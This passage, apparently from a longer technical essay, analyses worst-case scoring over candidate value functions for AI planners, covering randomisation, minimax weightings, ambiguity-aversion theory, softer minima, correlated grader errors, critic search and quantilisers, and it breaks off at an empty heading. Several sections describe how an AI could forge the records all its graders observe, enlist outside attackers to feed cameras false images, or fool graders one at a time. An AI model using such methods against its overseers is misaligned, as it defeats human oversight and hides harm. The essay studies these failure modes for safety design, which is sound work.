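Suppose an AI can run two errands, one after the other. The first scores 5 on candidate f and −3 on candidate g, and the second scores −3 on f and 5 on g. Together they score 2 whichever candidate is right, so an AI that takes one minimum over the whole plan runs both. An AI that takes a minimum at each step scores each errand at −3, for a total of −6, and runs neither.

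The per-step total can be lower than the whole-plan minimum, as in the earlier example with lava and ice, but never higher:

Σₜ minᵢ uᵢ(sₜ) ≤ minᵢ Σₜ uᵢ(sₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t. The per-step total is therefore still a floor under the plan's true value, though a lower one. In return, this floor needs a weaker condition. The true function can match one candidate on lava and another on ice, provided that at every step some candidate doesn't overrate what is happening. The lava robot probably benefited from this.

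Per-step minima are also easier to compute. The AI can work out the lowest score for each situation in advance and give an ordinary planner the result as a single reward function. Whole-plan minima can't be reduced to per-step rewards this way, because whether the second errand is worth running depends on whether the AI has run the first. Standard planners work backwards from the end and assume that past scores don't affect later choices.

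Taking the minimum at each step is equivalent to enlarging the candidate set. The per-step total equals the whole-plan minimum over every function formed by picking one candidate for each step. With two candidates and ten steps, there are 1,024 such functions. Researchers in robust planning call a set *rectangular* if it contains all these combinations. They are usually uncertain about how the world responds to actions, and a rectangular set lets the planner find the worst case one step at a time. Huang and colleagues say that this work produces very pessimistic policies. They suspect the lava robot's planner was also too pessimistic, and their own method applies one reward function to the whole task.

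Per-step scores also depend on how designers divide up time. If they count the two errands as one step, the score goes back up from −6 to 2.

### Averaging before or after the minimum

The coin toss between (5, 0) and (0, 5) from Taylor's proposal has a *minimum expected score* of 2.5. Each outcome has a minimum of 0, so averaging the minimums instead gives an *expected minimum* of 0. A safe compromise worth 2 on both candidates ranks below the coin toss by the first measure and above it by the second.

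The first measure seems more sensible when the candidates are rival guesses about one set of values. If one candidate is right, the toss has an expected true value of 2.5, no matter which candidate that is. The expected minimum is what people would get on average if an opponent could choose the true function after seeing the coin land.

But averaging first can allow plans that the minimum would rule out. Suppose the AI guarding the diamond can also bury the vault in concrete, which keeps the diamond in place but cuts off most of the cameras and sensors.

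| Plan | Video | Sensors | Location | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard honestly | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Fake the records | 12 | 12 | −3 | −3 |
| Bury the vault | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Toss a coin between the last two | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

The AI would reject either of the last two plans on its own, but it prefers a coin toss between them to honest guarding. The guarantee still holds, since the expected true value is 6.5 if location is the true function, but the diamond has a 50% chance of disappearing.

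The higher forged records score, the lower the probability of forging them needs to be. If they scored a million, an AI that planned to bury the vault could raise its expected video and sensor scores from 2 to about 16 by forging the records with a probability of one in 71,000. A gain on one candidate still can't directly offset a loss on another, but randomising lets the AI trade between outcomes and get a similar result. Banning coin tosses wouldn't prevent this, because the AI could make its choice depend on tomorrow's weather.

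The expected minimum does prevent it. A theft counts as −3 however good the footage looks, so the coin toss scores −0.5 and honest guarding scores higher. An AI that uses this measure is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, whose utility for each outcome is that outcome's lowest score. However, it also rejects hedges that people would want, such as the original coin toss.

Both measures average over chance outcomes instead of taking the minimum over them. If a plan has a 1% chance of a disaster that every candidate value function scores at −100, and otherwise leads to an outcome they all score at 10, it gets 8.9 on both measures.

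### The least favourable weighting

Once the AI can choose among plans at random, its problem becomes a two-player game. The AI picks a mixture of plans, and an opponent picks weights for the candidates that add up to 1. The AI then receives the weighted average of the candidates' expected scores. Syed and Schapire use John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that the order of play doesn't affect the value of such a game. With finitely many plans and candidates,

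max over mixtures of minᵢ E[uᵢ] = min over weightings λ of max over plans of Σᵢ λᵢuᵢ(p).

Call this value V, and call the opponent's best weights λ* the *least favourable weighting*. The mixture the worst-case rule chooses scores at least V on every candidate, so it also scores at least V under λ*. No plan scores more than V under λ*, so this mixture is also the best choice for a single value function, the average of the candidates weighted by λ*.

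For the options (5, 0) and (0, 5), the least favourable weights are one half each, and V is 2.5. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would let the AI get 3. In the diamond example, the best mixture forges the records with probability of about 48% and otherwise buries the vault, for a minimum of 6.83. The least favourable weighting puts about 0.34 on location and 0.66 on the two kinds of record combined. Under this weighting, forging the records and burying the vault both score 6.83, and honest guarding scores less.

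This weakens the claim that the worst-case rule avoids relying on any single score. When it can randomise, the AI chooses a plan that is optimal for one imperfect proxy, as an AI with a single value function does. Unlike that AI, it doesn't need anyone to supply the weights, and they change as the search finds new plans. If the forgery improves to 100 on video and sensors, the weight on location rises from 0.34 to 0.84, and the chance of forging falls to 12%. Also, an AI that maximised the weighted score could choose the forgery outright, because the forgery ties for first place on that score, even though only the right mixture has the high minimum.

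The theorem doesn't apply to an AI that has to commit to one plan. If three plans score (5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 2) under two value functions, the AI picks the third because its worst score is the highest, although no weighting of the two functions ranks that plan first.

### Computing the choice

For a short list of plans, an AI can score each one on every candidate and compare the minima. The number of possible policies is usually far too large for that. Syed and Schapire's algorithm instead plays the game repeatedly:

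1. Give every candidate the same weight.
2. Use an ordinary planner to find the best policy for the weighted average of the candidates.
3. Score that policy on each candidate, and reduce a candidate's weight more the better the policy does on it.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

After the last round, the AI picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it throughout. Syed and Schapire's candidates are the separate features on which reward depends, and their main version scores each policy relative to an expert's policy. Setting the expert's scores to zero gives the plain worst-case rule. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 to 1,000 candidates only triples the number of rounds. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of rounds.

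The guarantee covers the final mixture, not the individual policies found along the way. In the diamond example, the first round uses equal weights and returns the fake, which averages 7, compared with 6.67 for burying the vault and 6.33 for honest guarding. Syed and Schapire note that at least one policy in the final mixture must meet the guarantee on its own, but designers would need the true function to know which one.

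Huang and colleagues can't use this algorithm because it would need a separate weight for each extreme candidate in their set, and there may be exponentially many. Their exact method is slow in practice, so they also give an approximate one. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of the candidates chosen so far, and an opponent finds the plausible candidate that gives the past policies the lowest total. The approximate method adds random noise to both sums. With five features and 90% confidence, their formula requires about 100,000 rounds to guarantee a result within one point of the best minimum, and each round requires solving a new planning problem. Far fewer rounds may be enough, because the formula gives an upper bound.

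### A fixed choice or a policy that learns

Taylor gives an example in which the AI can learn about values before it acts. Outcome x₁ scores 5 on function v₁ and 0 on v₂, x₂ scores 0 and 5, and a compromise x₃ scores 3 on both. With no further information, the AI chooses the compromise. Suppose instead that it first receives a signal that identifies the right function 75% of the time. If it chooses x₁ or x₂ according to the signal, its expected score is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever function is right. This is better than the compromise, as is following any signal that is right more than 60% of the time.

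The AI needs only the probability of each signal if v₁ is right and if v₂ is right, not a prior probability for either function. Taylor compares this to frequentist statistics. The 3.75 is still an average, and the AI gets 0 a quarter of the time.

She also wants the AI to evaluate policies given everything its designers already know, because otherwise its guarantee may mean little to them. For example, an AI that doesn't know how a coin landed may value a plan at 2.5 on both functions when its designers can see that the plan will score 0 on one of them. An AI that doesn't know which universe it is in might even sacrifice v₂ in ours and make up for it by sacrificing v₁ in another.

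But the AI can't learn about values from information it has already conditioned on. Suppose the signal is a person's answer to a question, and the AI's starting information includes a record of the answer, which points to v₁. Given that record, the signal is certain to point to v₁ whichever function is right. Following the signal then means choosing x₁, which has a minimum of 0, so the AI returns to the compromise. The more the AI knows at the start, the less it can learn in this way, and Taylor saw no clear solution that would keep the safety guarantee. Designers could use the old information to remove candidates beforehand, but they would then need a cut-off for plausibility.

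### Independence and changes of mind

Even with a new signal, an AI that plans again after seeing it may abandon its policy. Suppose getting the signal lowers the final score by 0.5. Following the signal still scores 3.25 on either function after that reduction, so the AI gets it. The signal points to v₁, but v₂ is still in the candidate set, so the minimum is now −0.5 for x₁ and 2.5 for the compromise. The AI switches to the compromise and scores 2.5, when it could have scored 3 without getting the signal.

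This happens because the worst-case rule violates the *independence axiom* of expected-utility theory. Under this axiom, mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same odds, should not reverse a preference between them. The rule prefers (1, 1) to (5, 0). But if each is mixed half-and-half with (0, 5), the minima become 0.5 and 2.5, so the preference reverses. Similarly, choosing x₁ after one signal looks good beforehand only because the AI would have chosen x₂ after the other.

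The best-known defence of such preferences is Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989). It considers a person who has a set of probability distributions instead of one and judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler replace independence with two weaker axioms. *Certainty-independence* applies independence only when the option mixed into both actions is worth the same in every state of the world. For instance, mixing (1, 1) and (5, 0) half-and-half with (2, 2) gives minima of 1.5 and 1, which keeps the order. *Uncertainty aversion* says that a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. They prove that, together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when a person's choices fit their formula for some closed, convex set of distributions. If the unknown state is which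 candidate is right, and the set contains every weighting of the candidates, their formula becomes the worst-case rule.

The theorem shows that the rule follows from a consistent set of principles, but those principles concern a single choice. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that problems arise when people make several choices in a row. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet that pays 10 on red or yellow has an expected value of 6.67. A bet that pays 10 on black or yellow could have an expected value of only 3.33, because there may be no yellow balls. The worst-case chooser therefore bets on red or yellow. Someone then reveals that the ball isn't yellow. Black now has a probability of at least one third, but red's probability could be zero, so the chooser wants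 to switch to black. If the original bet carried a small fee, the chooser ends up with a bet on black or yellow minus the fee, and could have had that bet without paying it.

A chooser who foresees this can refuse to hear about the ball, or can stick to the original plan regardless. Al-Najjar and Weinstein find both responses absurd. Refusing means paying to stay ignorant, and sticking to the plan makes later choices depend on money already spent. For example, if adding yellow to the winning colours costs 3, the chooser pays and, if the ball isn't yellow, bets on red. If it costs 4, the chooser doesn't pay and bets on black, although the remaining gamble is the same apart from the lost money.

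Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these drawbacks come from a reasonable trade-off. A theory can fully have any two of three properties, but not all three: it allows every attitude to unknown odds, people judge each decision only by what is still ahead, and people always carry out their original plans. On his account, a person who refuses information still values it but values commitment more. He agrees that it is irrational to ignore future changes of mind and end up with a worse bet.

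Commitment is probably easier for an AI than for a person, because designers can have the AI choose a policy once and follow it. The danger is greater for systems that replan after each observation. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also think people who avoid unknown odds are misapplying a habit that makes sense when an opponent can rig the odds. That objection is weaker for an AI whose search exploits scoring errors much as an opponent would.

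Restricting the set is another way to prevent changes of mind. Epstein and Schneider (2003) show that Gilboa and Schmeidler's choosers carry out their plans if and only if the set of distributions is rectangular and they update each distribution by Bayes' rule. For the urn, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one lets the probability of black range from one ninth to 1, although everyone knows it is one third. The chooser then bets on black or yellow from the start and never switches, but has to ignore the known probability of black. Per-step minima have the same advantage and a similar drawback. An AI that uses them has a single reward function and no reason to reverse its plans, but it turns down the two errands.

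### Softer minima

Some designers replace the minimum with a formula that also gives some weight to the other scores, but this doesn't necessarily prevent changes of mind. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that a smoother rule for unknown odds needs a condition much like rectangularity to prevent them.

The softmin that Eckersley discusses can be written as

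−(1/k) ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−k uᵢ)].

The soft minimum of n scores approaches their average when k is small and their minimum when k is large. It never exceeds the minimum by more than ln(n)/k, so an AI that maximises it chooses a plan whose worst score is at most that far below the best achievable worst score. With three candidates and k = 1, this loss is at most 1.1 points, and the fake can't score above −1.9 however good its records look. With k = 0.01, the original fake scores 6.75 and beats honest guarding, which scores 6.33. Designers therefore have to choose k to suit the units of the scores.

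Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, transform each score x before averaging. Their preferred formula is ln(x + 1) for gains and 1 − exp(−x) for losses, so losses count much more than gains. With this formula, the fake loses in the diamond example, but logarithms have no upper limit, so a forgery that scored about 276,000 on both video and sensors would win.

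They tested several such formulas in four small grid worlds, each with one reward for doing the task and another for avoiding side effects. No formula was clearly best, and all the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well. The rewards' units still affected results during learning. In a world where the agent carries breakable bottles, multiplying the task reward by 100 barely changed the preferred formula's average result, from 5.57 to 5.38, but multiplying the side-effect penalty by 100 instead lowered it to −4.33.

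Another option is to score each plan by its mean minus a penalty on the variance, which engineers have tried with reward models for chatbots. Under this rule, high scores on some candidates can make up for a low score on another. With a penalty of 0.05 times the variance, honest guarding scores 6.32 and the original fake 4.5, but a forgery that scores 27 on video and sensors beats both with 7. The penalty also counts unusually high scores against a plan. A plan that scores 6, 6 and 100 loses to one that scores 6 on all three, even though its score is no lower on any candidate.

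Designers can also score a plan by averaging the worst fraction of its scores. With the lowest two of three, honest guarding scores 6 and the original fake 4.5, but a forgery that scores 100 on video and sensors gets 48.5. This average equals the minimum over all weightings that give no candidate more than half the weight, so Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem applies to it. The average is still a lower bound on the plan's true value if the true function is one of those weighted averages. If the true function is a single candidate, high scores on the other candidates can make the average higher than the plan's true value.

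Taylor considered keeping the minimum and adding a small multiple ε of the expected score on a favoured function u. If u also scores shutting down as zero, no candidate's expected score can fall below zero by more than ε times the expected gain on u. However, the AI might not stop when it learns that u is wrong. If pursuing u has lowered some candidates' scores, the AI may try to raise them again before stopping, which Taylor thought could be quite dangerous.

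## Whether one plan can fool every candidate

A deceptive plan can win under the worst-case rule only if every candidate value function scores it too high. This almost never happens when the candidates' errors are unrelated, but if the errors have a common cause, it can happen often enough for a powerful search to find such a plan.

### Independent and shared errors

A bad plan *fools* a candidate if the candidate does not veto it. In the diamond example, the lowest score for honest guarding is 6, so a theft fools any candidate that scores the theft at 6 or more.

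Suppose there are five candidates, and 1 bad plan in 1,000 fools any given one of them. If their errors are independent, the fraction of bad plans that fools all five is (1/1,000)⁵, or 1 in 10¹⁵. A search that covers a billion bad plans then has about a one-in-a-million chance of including one that fools all five. If there were only one candidate, about a million of those billion plans would fool it.

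Now suppose that 1 bad plan in a million fools all five candidates for a shared reason, perhaps because it forges a camera feed that they all use. The search will include about 1,000 of these plans. Designers who test the candidates separately are unlikely to notice, because each candidate's error rate rises only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.001 in 1,000.

In general, let s be the proportion of bad plans that trigger the shared cause, q the chance that any other bad plan fools a given candidate, and n the number of candidates. Then

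P(a bad plan fools all n) = s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

Adding candidates shrinks only the second term. The table gives the expected number of plans that fool every candidate in a search over a billion bad plans.

| Candidates | Independent errors only | With a shared cause (1 in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 0.000001 | 1,000 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 1,000 |

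Adding more candidates of the same sort after the third achieves almost nothing. Designers would have to make the shared cause of error rarer than 1 in a billion to bring the expected number of plans that fool every candidate in this search below one.

Errors can also coincide without a single cause, because some plans are harder to judge than others. Suppose 1 bad plan in 1,000 is hard to judge and has a 50% chance of fooling each of five candidates, while each of the rest has about a 1 in 2,000 chance. Each candidate's overall error rate is still about 1 in 1,000. But even if the candidates err independently on hard plans, 1 in 32 of those plans fools all five, so a search over a billion bad plans includes about 31,000 that do.

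Testing the candidates together would reveal frequent shared errors, but finding rare ones would take many more test plans. If engineers try 10,000 randomly chosen bad plans and none fools all five candidates, they can be 95% confident only that the shared error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in a million takes about 3 million plans, and these have to resemble the plans the search will produce.

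### What the candidates have in common

Candidates trained on the same human judgements tend to learn the same human mistakes. Drawing the candidates from a Bayesian posterior doesn't solve this, because many functions that fit the data well can contain the same false correlation. Adding judgements from people with different evidence helps more than training additional functions on the same judgements.

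The candidates may also depend on the same sensors, or on separate sensors whose recordings all pass through one computer that the AI can control.

Even candidates with the right values can give a bad plan a high score if the AI predicts its results wrongly. The AI has to predict what each plan will do, and it usually uses every candidate to score the same prediction. Suppose its model wrongly predicts that a courier will return the diamond after cleaning it. Then u₃, which scores the diamond's actual location, gives the plan a high score. The guarantee for a set that contains the true value function fails here, because that function is scoring a future that will not happen. Turner similarly argues that an AI that checks every possible plan will tend to select plans on which its model is most wrong.

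Designers could reduce this risk by pairing each value function with several predictive models and taking the minimum score over all the pairs. With five functions and four models, each plan gets 20 scores. The courier plan then loses if one model predicts that the courier will keep the diamond. This method accounts for uncertainty about values as well as the uncertainty about the world that Cohen and Hutter's agent handles, but it also gives every useful plan more chances to get a low score.

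Concepts that all the candidates share are harder to vary. Armstrong says in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that he studies how an AI could add new variables as its power and knowledge grow because some variables will be missing. A concept can also be present but too loose. Turner describes an AI that values whatever most strongly activates its internal concept of a diamond. A thorough search may find objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do, and every candidate that relies on the concept would overrate those objects.

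All these problems get worse as plans become less familiar. According to *AISC team report*, a 2023 report by an AI Safety Camp research team, the best-scoring actions are usually unlike the actions whose true value the designers know most about. An agent choosing among them therefore relies heavily on its prior assumptions about where its proxy is reliable. If the candidates share those assumptions, they can give an unfamiliar plan very similar scores even when there is no evidence about it.

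### Tampering with what every candidate observes

Forging the record is the hardest case because one action can defeat any number of candidates. Write o(p) for everything the candidates will observe if the AI carries out plan p, and suppose that each candidate's score depends only on these observations:

uᵢ(p) = fᵢ(o(p)).

If a theft leaves exactly the record that honest guarding would have left, o is the same for both plans. Every candidate fᵢ then gives the two plans equal scores, and adding more functions of the same record would not change this. The AI can break the tie in favour of the theft by making the forged record slightly cleaner than a real one.

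Most other scoring errors help a plan on only some candidates. If a candidate that scores video wrongly favors tidy rooms, for example, a plan that tidies the room might raise that score without affecting the sensors. An AI that controls the whole record can raise every score at once, even when the candidates reward different outcomes, because it can give each one the readings that score highest. Successful tampering also hides the evidence people would need to correct the candidates afterwards.

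Christiano has described how a system trained on human feedback could do this. The system predicts what its cameras will show after each plan, reviewers rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. If its predictive model is more accurate than the reviewers' understanding of the world, the system may find a way to gain influence that they can't recognise, and use that influence to feed false images to the cameras. These images can look better than any future the system could really bring about. Christiano thought this was likely to happen eventually but far from certain.

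A candidate that gives a low score to any plan that involves touching the cameras would stop the crudest tampering. But in Christiano's story, the system might change some configuration files in a way that creates a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. No step in that plan looks like tampering to someone who doesn't understand the files or the email.

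The score therefore has to depend on something besides the future record. It could use what the AI's model predicts about things no camera shows, such as where the diamond is or what code a distant computer is running. The model may contain this information, but people need a way to extract it. Christiano considers having AI assistants help people evaluate plans, but argues that they might fail too. Training may find the predictive model through a process too large to divide into tasks for the assistants, so the assistants can't explain what the model predicts off screen. People could refuse to use such a model, but they would lose its economically useful predictions.

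### Turner's objection to aiming at a score

Turner thinks the search for fool-proof candidates starts from a bad design. In the systems he considers, an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the actor's main or only aim is a high score. If some bad plan would get an enormous score, the actor has a strong incentive to look for it. This is true even if the grader is just a formula the AI computes internally, with no physical machine to tamper with.

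He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She could make him care about those things, or make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. The two versions behave alike at first. Then the boy who cares about her evaluations notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher, so she gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the teacher. As he becomes far more intelligent, he finds that writing certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted would get a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such plans.

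Turner's argument applies directly to the worst-case rule, because the minimum of several graders is itself a grader that gives each plan one score, g(p) = minᵢ uᵢ(p). An AI that cares only about g wants plans that fool all the candidates, and gains nothing from fooling only four of five. When a commenter proposed using a varied group of graders and favouring plans they agree on, Turner replied that the actor would still be trying to trick each grader while each grader tried to avoid being tricked. The commenter also suspected that a superintelligence could exploit the group.

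His argument also exposes a weakness in the figure of 1 in 10¹⁵, which assumes the AI draws plans at random. Suppose a plan has five parts, each affecting a different candidate's score, and 1 in 1,000 versions of each part fools its candidate. Random draws would take about 10¹⁵ attempts to get all five parts right. But the AI can find the candidate that gives the lowest score, vary the relevant part until that score rises, and then move on to the next candidate. This takes about 1,000 attempts per part, or 5,000 in all.

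The shortcut fails if fooling one candidate makes another harder to fool. For example, if the AI has to open the vault to forge the sensor readings, the video will show it doing so. Candidates give more protection when tampering with one's evidence shows up in another's than when their mistakes are merely unrelated.

Turner shows that the AI has a reason to look for a plan that fools every candidate, but not that one exists. If every attempt to fool them has a lower minimum score than honest guarding, the AI will guard honestly, however much it wants a high score. Turner accepts that a safe grader is possible in principle. For example, a grader that gives 1 to one fully specified plan and 0 to everything else leaves nothing to exploit. He expects trouble when people want the AI to achieve something they could not have specified themselves. He was about 95% confident that people will not train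 a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor.

### Planning, selection and values

Christiano replied that refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans may not be an option. Unless planning turns out to be ineffective, or people agree to avoid it because it is dangerous, he said, researchers will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. Turner answered that he objects to agents whose goal is to find whatever plan would get the highest rating, not to planning in general. He does not count a person who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun as such an agent.

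He instead wants an agent that holds the values itself. He describes a boy who values hard work, notices that talking about video games before class will distract him, and walks away from his friends. The boy's values affect which problems he notices, which plans occur to him, and how he judges those plans. The boy considers only a few plans, and he avoids lines of thought that he expects to mislead him, because being misled would stop him from working hard. He isn't trying to deceive himself, though other people could still deceive him.

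The researcher Wei Dai doubted that this removes the danger. People already think roughly this way, yet they still fall for scams and join cults, sometimes because of ideas they came up with themselves. An AI as capable as a whole society would have to consider at least as many ideas as that society does, so it might encounter dangerous ones just as often. Dai also pointed out that charitable funders receive proposals written to impress them, and they respond by improving their evaluations rather than concluding that evaluation is hopeless. Turner thought this made sense where such applicants already exist, but that nobody designing a charitable system from scratch should include them.

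The researcher Rohin Shah objected more broadly that any capable AI acts on strongly selected plans, and that a small error in what they are selected for can produce a bad outcome. An AI whose plans are scored by a grader may trick the grader, while an AI trained to hold values of its own may learn slightly wrong ones. The mother's son might learn to value challenging work and take harder and harder courses while his grades fall. If engineers reward an AI for making diamonds but some of the rewarded diamonds are only pictures, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. Shah argued that Turner had described the danger of a tricked grader without comparing it with the danger of learning the wrong values.

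Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. Someone obsessed with pink diamonds and someone obsessed with white ones would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an AI that cares only about evaluations would not. Shah answered that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as the AI can't exploit its errors. He also suggested showing the grader the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan. In the diamond example, a candidate that is given the AI's reason for sending the harmless-looking email is much more likely to score the plan low.

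Turner's argument is strongest against a search that tries every possible plan. It gives weaker support to his alternative, training an agent to hold values, because he admits that he doesn't know how to instil values perfectly or get the benefits of search without the risks. That training also relies on human judgements, sensors and concepts, so the shared causes of error remain. But if he is right, the agent would have no reason to seek out those errors once trained, whereas an AI that looks for the plan with the highest worst score would.

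### Demski and Maxwell on unusual plans

Demski and Maxwell discussed a similar problem in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. They were considering an AI that maximises the average score across its hypotheses about human values, so only some of their arguments apply to one that maximises the minimum score.

Maxwell proposed that the AI start with a wide range of hypotheses and narrow it by asking people questions. Asking about a plan is especially useful if even one plausible hypothesis rates the plan as very bad. The AI usually wouldn't need to ask about familiar plans, because the hypotheses agree about them. Demski replied that the AI would eventually run out of useful questions, because some hypotheses differ in ways that no available evidence can settle. It would then search hard for the plan that scores highest on the remaining hypotheses.

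He expected this search to lead to strange plans. There are many more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, and the hypotheses' scores vary more widely on them, so some will get higher scores than any familiar plan. Maxwell asked why an intelligent system would have ruled out every hypothesis that gives such a plan a low score. Demski answered that those hypotheses might remain but be outweighed by the others.

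Under the worst-case rule, other hypotheses can't outvote a low score, so this part of Demski's objection does not apply. But if scores vary widely, every candidate can still overrate the same bad plan. Suppose familiar plans score at most 6, and five candidates give bad unfamiliar plans independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. About 1 bad plan in 270 will average above 6, and about 1 in 50,000 will score above 6 on all five. A search over a billion bad plans would therefore still find about 20,000 that beat every familiar plan under the worst-case rule. With ten independent candidates, the expected number would be less than one. Demski also noted that people should trust scores for unfamiliar plans less than scores for familiar ones, even when an unfamiliar plan improves the score on every hypothesis.

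One way to act on that distrust is *calibration*, correcting scores according to how accurate similar scores were in the past. In Demski's example, plans with predicted values above 0.99 have true values that average 0.5. A calibrated system would learn to lower such predictions, which could change the plan it chooses. It could correct the minimum score in the same way and catch some errors the candidates share, even if their cause is unknown. But calibration requires someone to discover what earlier plans were really worth, and a successful forgery prevents that. Demski adds that extreme values the system has rarely encountered would remain a concern.

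### Inventing a critic for each plan

Later in the exchange, Maxwell suggested a remedy that doesn't require having the right candidates in advance. He imagined someone caring for a pet alien with unfamiliar values and little ability to communicate. The owner thinks of a very unusual idea that several hypotheses predict would make the alien extremely happy. Before trying it, a cautious owner would try to invent a new hypothesis that fits most or all of the alien's past behavior but predicts that the idea would accidentally kill it. Maxwell compared this to a planning exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and ask what went wrong.

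Applied to the worst-case rule, his suggestion gives this procedure:

1. Find the plan with the highest minimum across the current candidates.
2. Search for a new value function that fits the evidence about people's values and scores this plan below the best known safe plan's minimum.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the candidate set and return to step 1.
4. If it doesn't, accept the plan.

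In the diamond example, suppose the set contains only the video and sensor functions, so the fake wins with a minimum of 12. Past reviewers approved clean records when the diamond was also safe, so a function that scores the diamond's location fits those approvals too. The search for a critic finds this function, which gives the fake −3. Once the AI adds it to the set, honest guarding wins. This search could go beyond weighted sums of known features, unlike the search for a worst candidate that Huang and colleagues use.

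The procedure makes veto coverage easier to achieve, because the critic only has to object to the bad plans that would otherwise win, rather than to every bad plan in advance. But each time the critic blocks a plan, the AI moves on to the next-best one, so the procedure searches for plans that fool the critic as well as the candidates. Suppose 1,000 bad plans still beat honest guarding, and the critic independently has a 1% chance of missing each one. About ten will survive, and the AI will almost certainly choose one of them if no better honest plan turns up. Even if the critic misses only 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one bad plan survives is 63%.

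Those figures are too pessimistic if one objection rules out many plans. A value function based on the diamond's location gives a low score to every kind of theft, whatever the footage shows. If the 1,000 bad plans fall into five families, and the critic has a 1% chance of missing each family, the chance that any bad plan survives is only about 5%. Designers should therefore prefer critics that produce general objections over critics that find fault with one plan at a time.

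General objections also help with the opposite problem, that a new plan is too easy to condemn. Someone can nearly always write a function that agrees with all past judgements but gives −100 to the new plan, because the past judgements don't cover it. If such functions count as plausible, the AI will reject every new plan, good or bad. Designers could require simplicity by halving a function's prior probability for each extra bit in its description. An exception for one plan out of a billion takes about 30 bits, which divides the probability by about a billion. A rule that the diamond's location matters might take 10 bits, which divides it by about 1,000. A cut-off at one in a million would keep the location rule and exclude the exception. It would also keep some simple but absurd rules, such as "any new lock is a disaster", so people would still have to judge which objections are reasonable.

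The remedy works best when the AI has the concepts needed to recognise the problem. The critic can object to a forged record without detecting the forgery, because it only has to consider that the record could be wrong about the diamond. But if the critic uses the same faulty predictive model as the candidates, it will also predict that the courier brings the diamond back. And if the harm involves something the AI has no concept of, the critic can't describe a function that penalises it. Maxwell said that someone who fails to invent the correct hypothesis in the alien example probably isn't very smart. That may be true when the evidence and concepts are available, but intelligence alone can't supply information about human values that the system never received.

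Maxwell also suggested always including a baseline hypothesis that gives every plan the average score. Under the worst-case rule, designers could apply this baseline only to unfamiliar plans. If such plans are worth 2 on average, none can have a worst score above 2, so honest guarding wins with a worst score of 6. This works even when nobody can say what is wrong with a plan, as long as the AI can recognise it as unfamiliar. A forgery that resembles ordinary guarding would still get through, and the AI would reject every new idea that is better than ordinary guarding.

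## Limiting the search to plans the scores can be trusted on

Designers can also use familiarity to define the candidate set. Suppose they have one proxy u and a *trusted distribution* D, which gives the probability that a trusted person would choose each plan. They don't know which plans u scores wrongly, but they have evidence that its average error on plans drawn from D is at most some number k. The candidate set can then contain every value function that fits this evidence, including functions nobody has thought of. With this set, an AI that follows the worst-case rule will limit its search.

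Write each candidate as u − c, where c(p) is the *hidden cost* of plan p, the amount by which the proxy overrates it. Candidates on which the proxy underrates plans can be ignored, because they never lower the minimum. The AI picks a distribution S over plans to maximise

min over c of E_S[u − c], where c ≥ 0 and E_D[c] ≤ k.

Here E_S and E_D are averages over plans drawn from S and from D. The solution takes three steps.

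1. For a given S, find the worst c. A unit of hidden cost on plan p adds D(p) to the average that k limits, and S(p) to the AI's expected loss. The worst candidate therefore puts all the cost on the plan with the largest S(p)/D(p), the one whose probability the AI has raised most. The expected loss is k times that ratio.
2. Call the largest ratio 1/q. The worst-case score of S is then E_S[u] − k/q.
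3. For a given q, no plan may have a probability above D(p)/q. The AI gets the highest proxy score within this limit by raising the best-scoring plans to it until the probabilities add up to 1, and dropping all the others.

The AI therefore samples from the top fraction q of trusted plans, ranked by proxy score. Taylor named this kind of agent a *quantiliser*. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, illustrates the need for it with an AI that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser imitates the trusted person at q = 1 and, as q approaches zero, becomes a maximiser restricted to plans that D includes.

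Suppose the trusted plans have an average hidden harm of k = 0.01, and a quantiliser picks at random from the top q = 0.1 of them by proxy score. Its expected hidden harm is then at most k/q = 0.1. For example, one plan in 10,000 might be a disaster with a hidden harm of 100, while the rest have none. If the proxy rates the disaster highest, a maximiser always picks it, for a harm of 100. The quantiliser picks it on average once in 1,000 choices, for an expected harm of 0.1.

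With a quantiliser, the number of plans the AI considers no longer matters much. In the earlier example, where one plan in a million is a harmful fake with a proxy score of 20, a 0.1-quantiliser returns a fake about once in 100,000 choices, even if it considers ten million plans. Designers can also use the minimum score across several candidate value functions as the proxy. A q-quantiliser is then at most 1/q times as likely as a trusted person to pick a harmful plan that scores well on every candidate.

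### Choosing how far to search

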